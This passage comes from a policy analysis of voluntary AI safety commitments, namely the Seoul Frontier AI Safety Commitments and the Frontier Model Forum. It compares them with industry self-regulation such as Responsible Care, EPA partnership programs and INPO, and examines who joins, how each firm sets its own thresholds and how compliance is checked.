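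Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled their own records on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, they looked at the other plants each firm owned. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then cost the company less, but the pressure would give it no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. The researchers could therefore use conditions in New Jersey to help predict membership when studying the Louisiana plant. This method fails if companies readily carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. They used statistical tests to check for this.

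Membership did not, on average, reduce pollution relative to a plant's size, measured by number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was reducing this pollution by 6% a year, so the increase offset about a year's progress.

In the uncorrected figures, this kind of pollution fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% a year at others. The difference disappeared once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for other differences between the plants, such as their size, earlier pollution and exposure to federal rules on toxic emissions. An investor comparing the two trends would have credited Responsible Care with improvements it had not caused.

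The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it with King and Lenox's study among those that found voluntary programs counterproductive. They note that other researchers argue just as firmly that such programs work.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found results more favourable to the program. One possible reason is that a serious accident is expensive for the company that has it, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a club for AI developers might do more to prevent failures that hurt its members than to reduce dangers that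 fall mainly on the public.

The association later tightened its rules. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security program with third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the association required every participant to obtain independent certification from 2005. The pollution studies cover earlier years, so they are evidence about a program without outside audits. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King has an interest in that claim, but his broader conclusion that effective programs tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat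 of regulation fits the contrast with ISO 14001.

### Which firms a weak program attracts

Like Responsible Care, the American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes was a trade-association program that had no discernible effect on environmental performance, according to the research that Potoski and Prakash review.

In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programs to look for adverse selection and to see whether a credible threat of expulsion keeps out firms with poor records. Potoski and Prakash cite the study as evidence that some programs attract environmental leaders and others attract laggards, so adverse selection is a danger but not inevitable. However, four programs are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion, because they also differed in industry and type of pollution.

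King and Lenox describe another harm of weak programs. Without a common program, firms would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common program can act as a "smoke screen" that makes the firms look alike. It may also help a firm defend itself after an accident by letting it claim that it followed accepted practice. A poorly enforced program can therefore leave stakeholders knowing less than they would without it.

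Many voluntary programs have weak rules. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014), in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compared the rules of more than 400 programs around the world. The rules varied widely, and some programs had strong standards but so little monitoring that members could ignore the standards. Programs with weak standards could claim to achieve as much as strict ones, and consumers had trouble telling the two apart. The study did not measure results, but it suggests that bad programs can make a good one less credible.

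### Government programs with large rewards

Only a government can reward members of a voluntary program with relief from government rules. Yet *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008), a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) voluntary programs, found that those offering the most relief had the fewest members. The study began with three prominent programs.

| Program | What a firm had to do to join | Reward | Members |
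|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (1991) | Send a short letter promising to reduce any of 17 toxic chemicals by any amount | A certificate | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track (2000) | Complete a 29-page application, have a good legal record and an independently assessed management system, and promise four improvements | Publicity, fewer routine inspections and minor exemptions | 533 by April 2008 |
| Project XL (1995) | Negotiate an agreement with regulators, campaigners and local groups | Waivers of specific environmental rules | Just over 50 |

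Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to political risk. If an agency publicly honours a company that later has a serious accident, the agency faces hostile hearings and possibly a smaller budget. Larger rewards expose it to more criticism, so it protects itself by making entry harder. Environmental groups opposed exemptions for Performance Track members, and the EPA kept the exemptions small. It expected those it introduced in 2004 to save members a combined total of about $700,000 over three years. Many firms decided this was not worth the paperwork.

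Project XL offered much more. Its agreement with Intel spared one semiconductor plant 30 to 50 permit reviews a year, which may have saved the company millions of dollars. However, an agreement took 26 months on average, and an early study estimated that it typically cost a company about $350,000. President Clinton had promised 50 agreements in the first year, but the EPA took five years to reach that number.

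The researchers then scored the EPA's 29 active partnership programs for the difficulty of joining and the size of the reward. All three of the most demanding programs offered a large reward, and none of the easy ones did. SunWise, which taught schoolchildren about the dangers of sun exposure and required almost nothing of schools, had around 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, which offered chemical companies faster regulatory treatment in return for training and detailed risk assessments, had qualified three businesses in nearly three years.

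Far more schools could join SunWise than chemical companies could join Sustainable Futures, and Coglianese and Nash did not adjust for such differences. They found one fairer comparison in a program on indoor air quality that offered school districts two levels of award. The easier level had 54 members and the harder one 44, a small gap in the expected direction.

Membership figures are also a poor measure of what a program achieved. Emissions of the chemicals targeted by the 33/50 program fell by more than half between 1988 and 1995, but 28% of the reduction came before the program began. Another large part came from a single chemical that an international treaty was phasing out. Members cut their emissions by 49% between 1991 and 1994 and non-members by 30%, but researchers disagree about how much of the gap the program caused. One study linked the program to a 28% decline in emissions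 from the chemical industry. Another excluded the two chemicals covered by the treaty and found no reduction in emissions in most industries and an increase in the chemical industry. The EPA never checked whether individual companies kept their promises.

The EPA's Performance Track program screened applicants carefully, but the agency's inspector general reported in 2007 that some members did worse than their industry's average on legal compliance or toxic releases.

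A small membership would be less of a problem in frontier AI. Fifty members was disappointing for a program open to every organisation the EPA regulated, but it is more than twice the number of companies that have signed the Seoul Commitments. But the political risk applies in full, because a government that rewarded AI developers for joining a club could expect some of the blame if a member's model later contributed to a disaster.

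### Nuclear operators and their institute

Among industry clubs, AI researchers most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model. American nuclear operators founded it after the Three Mile Island accident, and it sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise bad practice that an outsider might miss. INPO gives each plant a grade, which it keeps from the public but shares with the industry's chief executives. The head of a badly run company therefore has to face colleagues who know how its plants scored and whose own businesses it endangers.

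Poor grades also have financial consequences. INPO works closely with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, and the insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. Because the members pay for one another's losses, they have a direct interest in finding the careless ones.

INPO has no authority to close a plant or dismiss its managers, so its strongest sanction depends on the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a member. In one case, the commission made its own inspection and then ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how INPO brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the commission.

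INPO keeps its grades secret and all American nuclear operators belong to it, so neither a grade nor membership helps the public choose a safer operator. The rewards and penalties come from fellow operators, an insurer and a regulator, who know enough to tell a good plant from a bad one. Secrecy probably encourages plant staff to speak frankly to inspectors, but it means outsiders have to trust INPO to act on what it learns.

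*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The evidence is historical, since there are no comparable American operators outside INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that programs in concentrated industries usually enrol nearly every firm at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to measure. American reactors became safer while INPO, the insurer and the regulator were all active, and nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. The Forum's effects are also hard to measure because its membership is nearly complete.

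### How far the nuclear and aviation comparisons hold

Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons, equally from aviation and nuclear power. From these they make five recommendations for industry consortia, including the Forum and one set up by the US AI Safety Institute, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply companies' own expertise and resources to new risks. Their evidence consists of case histories, incident statistics and expert assessments, which are better suited to explaining how these initiatives operate than to measuring their effect.

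The comparison with nuclear power holds best for the firms' motives. In both industries, a few companies run a complex technology that makes the public uneasy, and they share the blame for accidents. Frontier developers also have staff who could judge a competitor's precautions better than most outsiders. The Forum could organise inspections by members' engineers without a new law, if it followed competition rules and members agreed to let the inspectors in.

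Competition makes that agreement harder to get. For most of INPO's early history, American power companies served separate territories, so an operator could explain a safety improvement to another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and details of a company's model tests may reveal what the model can do. Allowing a rival's engineers to visit would therefore carry a commercial risk that visits between distant power stations did not.

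The Forum also lacks the two institutions that back INPO's judgments. Its members have no mutual insurer to pool the cost of accidents and charge careless members more. American law also doesn't require a licence to develop a frontier model, whereas a nuclear plant needs a federal licence to operate. If the Forum copied INPO's inspections and confidential grades without this backing, it would be closer to the early Responsible Care program than to INPO. It would have better information about its members than Responsible Care did, but no more power to act on it.

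Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of knowing roughly what to look for, because operators had years of experience with reactors when they founded INPO. A nuclear plant changes little from one inspection to the next, but a frontier developer may replace its leading model several times between inspections two years apart, so a grade would soon go out of date.

Aviation offers a different model, based on learning from minor problems before they cause a crash. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the American aviation industry and government that analyses safety data. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers to both the company and a shared organisation that would look for patterns across the industry.

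A shared reporting system could work well for frequent faults that users notice and want to report. Airlines operate so many flights that small warning signs add up to useful statistics. The severe risks covered by the Seoul Commitments produce much less such data. A person who has persuaded a model to help with a weapon will not report it, and a developer may discover a dangerous ability in its own tests long before the public can use the model. For those risks, the system would depend on companies disclosing what they find internally.

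## Who may join and what members promise

Outsiders learn about the most severe AI risks mainly from what developers decide to tell them. Companies promised in the Seoul Commitments to look for such risks, act on them and report on what they do. The Forum, by contrast, requires evidence of some of these practices before it admits a firm.

### The eight commitments

The UK government published eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes. Commitments I to V concern the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Commitment VI concerns accountability, while VII and VIII concern openness towards outsiders, including governments. Signatories agreed to show how they had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

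| Commitment | What the firm must do | Who settles the key terms | Could an outsider spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The firm decides what counts as an assessment and when one is appropriate | Rarely, because the firm may have run tests it did not publish |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them with examples, and monitor how close its models come | The firm, with input from its home government and others "as appropriate" | Missing thresholds, yes; a crossed threshold, seldom |
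| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased models | The firm | A missing explanation, yes; weak safeguards, sometimes |
| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and hold the model back if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | The firm, which assesses the remaining risk itself | Only through a leak, an admission or outside tests |
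| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV | The firm, with no minimum amount | Almost never |
| VI | Adhere to I to V, assign responsibility and provide sufficient resources | The firm decides what is sufficient | Only in part |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out I to VI, and share more with trusted bodies | The firm weighs danger and commercial secrecy against the benefit to society | Complete silence, yes; selective disclosure, rarely |
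| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge its risks, its framework and its adherence | The firm chooses whom to involve | Yes, by looking for the explanation |

Outsiders can most easily check promises to publish something. Anyone can read a framework and see whether the company explains what part outsiders play in its risk assessments, as Commitment VIII requires. But a company could keep this promise by writing that outsiders play no part.

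The most demanding promise is in Commitment IV. A signatory may go on developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its thresholds. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. A firm that keeps this promise could lose its lead over rivals, which may be worth more to it than a good reputation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure. It would be strong if someone else set the threshold or measured the risk, but the company does both. An outside researcher might be able to show that a released model is more dangerous than its developer's threshold allows, but could not do so for a model used only internally unless the developer gave them access.

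These duties cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a company need not assess a model slightly weaker than the best one available. No outside body decides which models count.

The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), guarding unreleased models against theft, helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and researching risks to society. The list contains no amounts or deadlines, so a company that did a little of each could say it had kept its word.

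Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The text of the pledge stays fixed, but the rules that matter in practice are in each company's own framework. By explaining the change, a company can loosen those rules without breaking the pledge.

### Each firm sets its own limits

Let $\tau_i$ be the highest risk that firm $i$ will accept, and $\hat r_i$ the firm's own estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. Under Commitment IV, the firm may go ahead when

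$$\hat r_i \le \tau_i.$$

The firm chooses $\tau_i$ and also produces $\hat r_i$.

Suppose tests show that a new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 30%. One company has set its limit at doubling a novice's chances, so it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Another has set its limit at a 50% chance of success, so it can release an identical model unchanged, and both companies will have kept their commitments. A third company might not list this danger among its severe risks, so it would have no threshold to cross.

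Real frameworks differ in similar ways, as a comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows. Amazon's framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research, while Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The companies also expressed their limits differently. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, and Google attached "alert thresholds" to tests meant to give early warning. Meta graded the risk itself and allowed release with suitable safeguards if the risk was "moderate".

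Signatories' freedom to set their own thresholds changes how adverse selection works. In the simple model of joining and shirking, the club fixes the standard, and a careless firm has to break the rules to avoid the cost $c$. A Seoul signatory can choose a lenient threshold, which lowers $c$, and then comply honestly. Even if every signatory kept its promises, a customer would learn little from the pledge about how much risk any of them accepts. Better detection of shirkers would not solve this problem, because firms with lenient thresholds may not be shirking.

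The signatories did accept some limits on their discretion. Their thresholds should take account of advice from trusted bodies, including home governments "as appropriate", and should fit any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. A firm's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Zhipu.ai would consult Beijing and Mistral AI would consult Paris, and the advice may differ. The most useful condition is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies often fall short of this because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), their risk thresholds are often implicit. A company reveals them by restricting access or delaying a release, without tying them to measurable evidence of harm.

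On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. More than two years later, in July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was still developing ideas for common thresholds on cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Under its proposal, outsiders could compare and audit companies' thresholds immediately, and an oversight body could enforce them if governments later created one. Any company could still set itself a stricter limit. According to the paper, developers also have a selfish reason to want common thresholds, because one company's precautions achieve less when its rivals do not take comparable ones.

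### Who signed

Sorted by headquarters, the UK government's list of signatories is as follows.

| Headquarters | Original signatories, May 2024 | Added February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
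| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The sponsors published no criteria for joining. They may have chosen informally which companies to approach, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the participants as "self-selected", and the list of signatories supports this. The last four companies joined only days before the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The sponsors did not require them to have a finished framework before joining, and two of the four, MiniMax and 01.AI, still had none that November. Signatories also did not need to build the most capable models. Samsung's published safety framework, for example, covers AI that runs on users' own devices, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

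The leading American developers have all adopted the pledge, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make some of the most capable models that anyone can download, have not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is therefore inaccurate when it describes the pledge as adopted by "all the frontier AI companies". No published rule kept the Chinese companies out, so they presumably chose not to join or were never invited. Either way, a buyer cannot conclude from their absence that they failed a test.

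### The Forum's three criteria

The Forum does have an entry test, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out its three parts.

First, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for this purpose, as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Suppose the best of those older models scores 70 on a set of tests and today's best model scores 95. A new model scoring 71 would qualify, but it would fall outside the Seoul Commitments because it does not match the most advanced models. The Forum chose its broad definition to include more companies that could contribute.

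The second criterion, a track record of safety, has several requirements:

- The firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- It must show that it assesses safety throughout a model's life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release.
- It must show that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

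An outsider can check the first requirement by reading the company's website. The applicant gives the evidence for the other two to the Forum, and the public may never see it. None of the requirements sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A company could satisfy the second by describing a review that can delay a release, even if the company has never delayed one.

The third criterion is a clear intention to contribute. Members must take part in the Forum's workshops and other activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If six members had shared the 2025 amount equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is very little for any of them but might deter a small company.

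The Frontier Model Forum has so far admitted only Amazon and Meta, which it announced on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul Commitments. Neither had published a safety framework at the time, so the Forum must have accepted some lesser evidence of a good record, which it did not publish. Its board consists of representatives of member firms, so existing members oversee the organisation that decides whether to admit their competitors. Four of the six board members named in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. They could ask engineers at their companies to examine an applicant's safety record, but the criteria do not require it.

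xAI would almost certainly pass the capability test, and it has never joined. Whether it applied is not public. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the Forum has ever refused a company over its safety record, which would be the clearest evidence that the second criterion matters.

### The Forum's current members

The latest explicit list of members is in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. He named "six member firms": Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The membership page lists the same six, and the board in the December 2025 annual report has one person from each.

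In August and November 2026, however, the Frontier Model Forum's home page named only the four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta have left, because the page may be out of date. In November it still promoted a technical report from April 2025, when the Forum already had six members. If the three-year minimum runs from the date of admission, Amazon and Meta also owe support until May 2027. The Forum most likely had six members in June 2026 and has announced no change since.

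For a club's name to serve as a credential, outsiders need a reliable list of its members. A customer who checked the Forum's home page in November would have concluded that Amazon was not a member.

### Strict standards, long rosters and the two groupings

The Seoul Commitments mostly favor a large membership over strict standards. Entry is open, each firm largely decides how demanding its duties are, and 20 companies from six countries have signed. The sponsors might have lost some signatories if they had set a common threshold for biological risk or required every entrant to accept an outside audit. Losing them would have mattered because the pledge was meant to include Chinese and Emirati developers as well as American ones.

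The Forum's much shorter roster mostly reflects the size and technical strength of the applicants, whereas in a green club it would usually suggest stricter standards. A careful start-up with a modest model cannot join, whatever its safety record, while a large developer needs mainly documents, procedures and some research funding. For most companies, the hardest part of joining is building a frontier model. They would want to do that anyway, so the expense does not count towards $c$, the cost of complying.

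A club can therefore be exclusive and still have lenient standards. The Forum's criteria still have some value as a minimum, because a developer that denied its models posed serious risks, or refused to publish any guidelines for managing them, could not join without changing its position.

### Green's defence of pseudo-clubs

A weak program might still be useful if it spreads methods that governments can later enforce. The political scientist Jessica Green (2015) makes this argument about climate policy in *The strength of weakness*. Green uses the term "pseudo-clubs" for programs in which membership is fluid, the benefits are small, and it is debatable whether anyone can keep outsiders from enjoying them. Enforcement is rare and usually minimal. In the strictest cases Green found, a participant that broke the rules could lose only the right to advertise its participation.

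Green's main example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for measuring an organisation's emissions. Two non-profits wrote it and put it online for anyone to use. They did not check whether users followed it, and they gave compliant users no label to display. It was hardly a club by the ordinary test of club theory. Yet it became the usual way for companies to measure their emissions and the basis for nearly every later standard of this kind. In 2009 the American government ordered federal agencies to set targets for reducing their emissions and to report them using rules based on the Protocol. Britain also based its reporting rules for listed companies on the Protocol. At least eight countries had made reporting compulsory, and four of them appeared to have used the Protocol.

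In Green's account, weak requirements helped the method for measuring emissions spread. Joining demands almost nothing, so reluctant companies do not stay away. The companies that join also come from many industries and countries, and each can pass the method on to organisations that a close-knit group would never reach. Each new user makes the method more useful to the others. By the time a government decides to regulate, most companies already measure their emissions in the same way and have less reason to fight over the rules.

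The argument depends on a distinction between coordination and cooperation. Two AI developers coordinate when they agree on a format for reporting test results. They need no penalties, because both benefit from using the format and neither gains by switching to another. Agreeing to hold back dangerous models takes cooperation, which usually does need penalties because each developer can gain by releasing a model while the other waits. Green thinks pseudo-clubs can solve coordination problems and leave governments better placed to solve cooperation problems.

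Green does not claim that this always happens. Industries sometimes set up weak programs to prevent stricter laws, and companies may move to wherever the rules are loosest. A large group of firms could also agree on how to measure their emissions without reducing them. Green writes that "governments will have to finish the job" of reducing emissions.

### How far the defence fits safety frameworks

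The Seoul Commitments resemble a pseudo-club in most respects, though the British government's official list makes membership less fluid than in Green's examples. The Frontier Model Forum restricts membership but publishes much of its guidance. Its *Publications* page has papers on thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessments and the components of a safety framework. A developer outside the Forum can use them all without paying or making any promise, just as a company can use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

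Safety frameworks did spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first ones to September 2023, eight months before the pledge at the Seoul summit. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that more than half of the dozen companies that had published or announced a framework by late 2025 did so that year, and the Seoul deadline fell in February. METR's list of companies with published frameworks includes Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Neither belongs to the Forum, and both are well outside the small group of developers that began the practice, which is the kind of spread Green describes. The timing suggests that the pledge helped, but it cannot show how many of these companies would have published a framework anyway, especially with legislation on the way in Europe and California.

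Most of the frameworks also contain what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Agreement may go further on biological risk, where the Forum's annual report describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, the point at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. This is the Forum's own description of its members' views, and it does not describe a number or test that all of them have promised to use.

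Frameworks that are similar in form still differ in quality. Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. No real company scored that high, but the gap shows that good practices in use at one developer had mostly not reached the others. The study also found that many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them.

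The Greenhouse Gas Protocol gave its users a method for producing comparable figures, and this method was the part governments could adopt. The Seoul Commitments spread a type of document without a common measure to put in it. Firms may also find it harder to agree on such a measure than on a method for counting emissions. Any common threshold would force some developers to hold back models that others could release, so choosing one is partly a problem of cooperation, which pseudo-clubs are poorly suited to solving.

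Nonetheless, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require frameworks of this kind. Green hoped for this step, but a law that requires a framework while letting each developer choose its own thresholds would carry the pledge's greatest weakness into law.

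## Who checks compliance

Neither grouping's published rules make anyone responsible for checking whether firms keep their commitments. Research groups and campaigners did some of this checking for the Seoul Commitments, mostly using what companies publish. In 2026, a few companies also let outside evaluators see unreleased models and internal documents.

### What the two groupings provide for

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the UK government's press release announcing the pledge that companies would provide "transparency and accountability" on their plans. The text of the pledge contains no audit, secretariat or complaints procedure. Under the commitment on accountability, each firm is to assign roles and review its own governance.

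Under Commitment VII, the closest thing to a reporting duty, signatories publish how they are carrying out the other commitments. It doesn't specify a format, a schedule or a recipient for the reports. It also doesn't specify which unpublished details companies should share with governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that question. The UK government's web page for the pledge lists one update since publication, which added the later signatories in February 2025. The page doesn't report whether any signatories have complied.

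*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* defines accountability as requiring both information and a competent body that can make a firm justify its conduct and impose consequences. The paper rates the American system for approving medical devices as strong on this measure because regulators review devices before sale, keep a database of reported harms and can order recalls. The Seoul Commitments give outsiders some information, but no body can require a signatory to explain its conduct.

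The Forum asks applicants for evidence of a safety record, but its published criteria do not provide for later audits or a way for outsiders to submit complaints. It also publishes guidance on safety frameworks, but this does not let it detect firms that choose to ignore that advice.

Even the Forum's arrangement for sharing information about threats is hard for outsiders to check. In February 2026, the Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" such information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The Forum did not say which firms had shared what. The public therefore could not tell if a member read the others' warnings but contributed none of its own, though the other members might notice.

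### Who has published a framework

The promise to produce a safety framework was the easiest to check because it had a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. Days after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the pledge.

METR keeps an index of published frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it showed the following.

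| What the firm had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing AI governance; Samsung, a framework for AI on users' devices |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

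Meta and xAI appear in the top row although The Midas Project had faulted both. METR and The Midas Project checked at different times and used different criteria. METR lists a document if it exists and notes that listing is not an endorsement, while The Midas Project looked for every component of the promise.

No complete count for 2026 seems to exist. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on seven of the 20 signatories. Five had published frameworks, but Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had not, 16 months after the deadline. The Index does not cover the other four firms in the bottom row. If none of the original twelve has withdrawn its framework, between 12 and 18 signatories had one in June 2026.

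A framework can also change after publication. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, going back to September 2023. Five date from 2026. To check whether Anthropic followed its policy in a particular month, a reader must first find the version then in force, which METR's archive of old versions makes possible. Comparing versions also shows when a company has loosened its rules. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

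### From having a framework to following it

A web search shows whether an AI company has a safety framework. Judging whether the framework is adequate takes expertise and some standard to judge it by, and finding out whether the company follows it usually takes evidence that only the company has.

METR compared the contents of the 12 frameworks in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six (Anthropic's, G42's, Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's) contained all three. Under the Seoul text, firms can define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily breach the commitments. But the text clearly includes a promise not to develop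 or deploy a model whose risks the firm cannot control, and Cohere's framework had no conditions for halting development or deployment.

Readers with stricter standards have been more critical. Besides the vagueness that Schaffelder and colleagues criticised, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of missing numerical thresholds, weak independent auditing and uncertainty over who in the company makes the decision. A company could score badly on these points and still keep the Seoul Commitments, because they let it set its own thresholds.

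There is little public evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. The Institute's Index describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. It attributes Anthropic's entry to the company's own survey response, and xAI did not return the survey. These entries are statements that could later embarrass the companies, but they are almost useless for detecting shirkers, since a shirker would fill in the survey the same way.

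### The study of the White House commitments

The most thorough attempt to check AI companies' promises concerns an earlier pledge, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, watermarking, and securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Like the sponsors of the Seoul Commitments, the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

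*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pledge's own wording to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company scored a point for each indicator that its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the pledge's vague wording.

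The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt extra time explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect the earlier signers' existing practices fitted the pledge better.

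Forum membership matches the scores even more closely than signing date does. The Forum's six members, all July signers, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the ten companies outside the Forum averaged 40.7%. The seventh July signer, Inflection AI, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

Like the raw pollution figures for Responsible Care, this difference between members and non-members cannot show what membership caused. The Forum's members are among the largest and best-staffed developers, and Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months when the scoring period ended. About three of the 34 points also come from a single indicator, on belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Companies earned credit on it largely by being in the Forum.

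The scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose. A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about the security of model weights, where they scored worst. The paper gives the average score there as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the paper's table of scores and zero in its text.

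High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, partly because many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct undermined it.

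All 16 companies published an account of what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Club theory would predict this difference where customers reward some kinds of disclosure and nobody rewards others.

The researchers did not always accept companies' own accounts of their compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a program that pays people who report security flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems. A similar study of the Seoul Commitments would be harder, because their central duties concern tests and decisions that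 companies make in private.

### Outsiders with inside access

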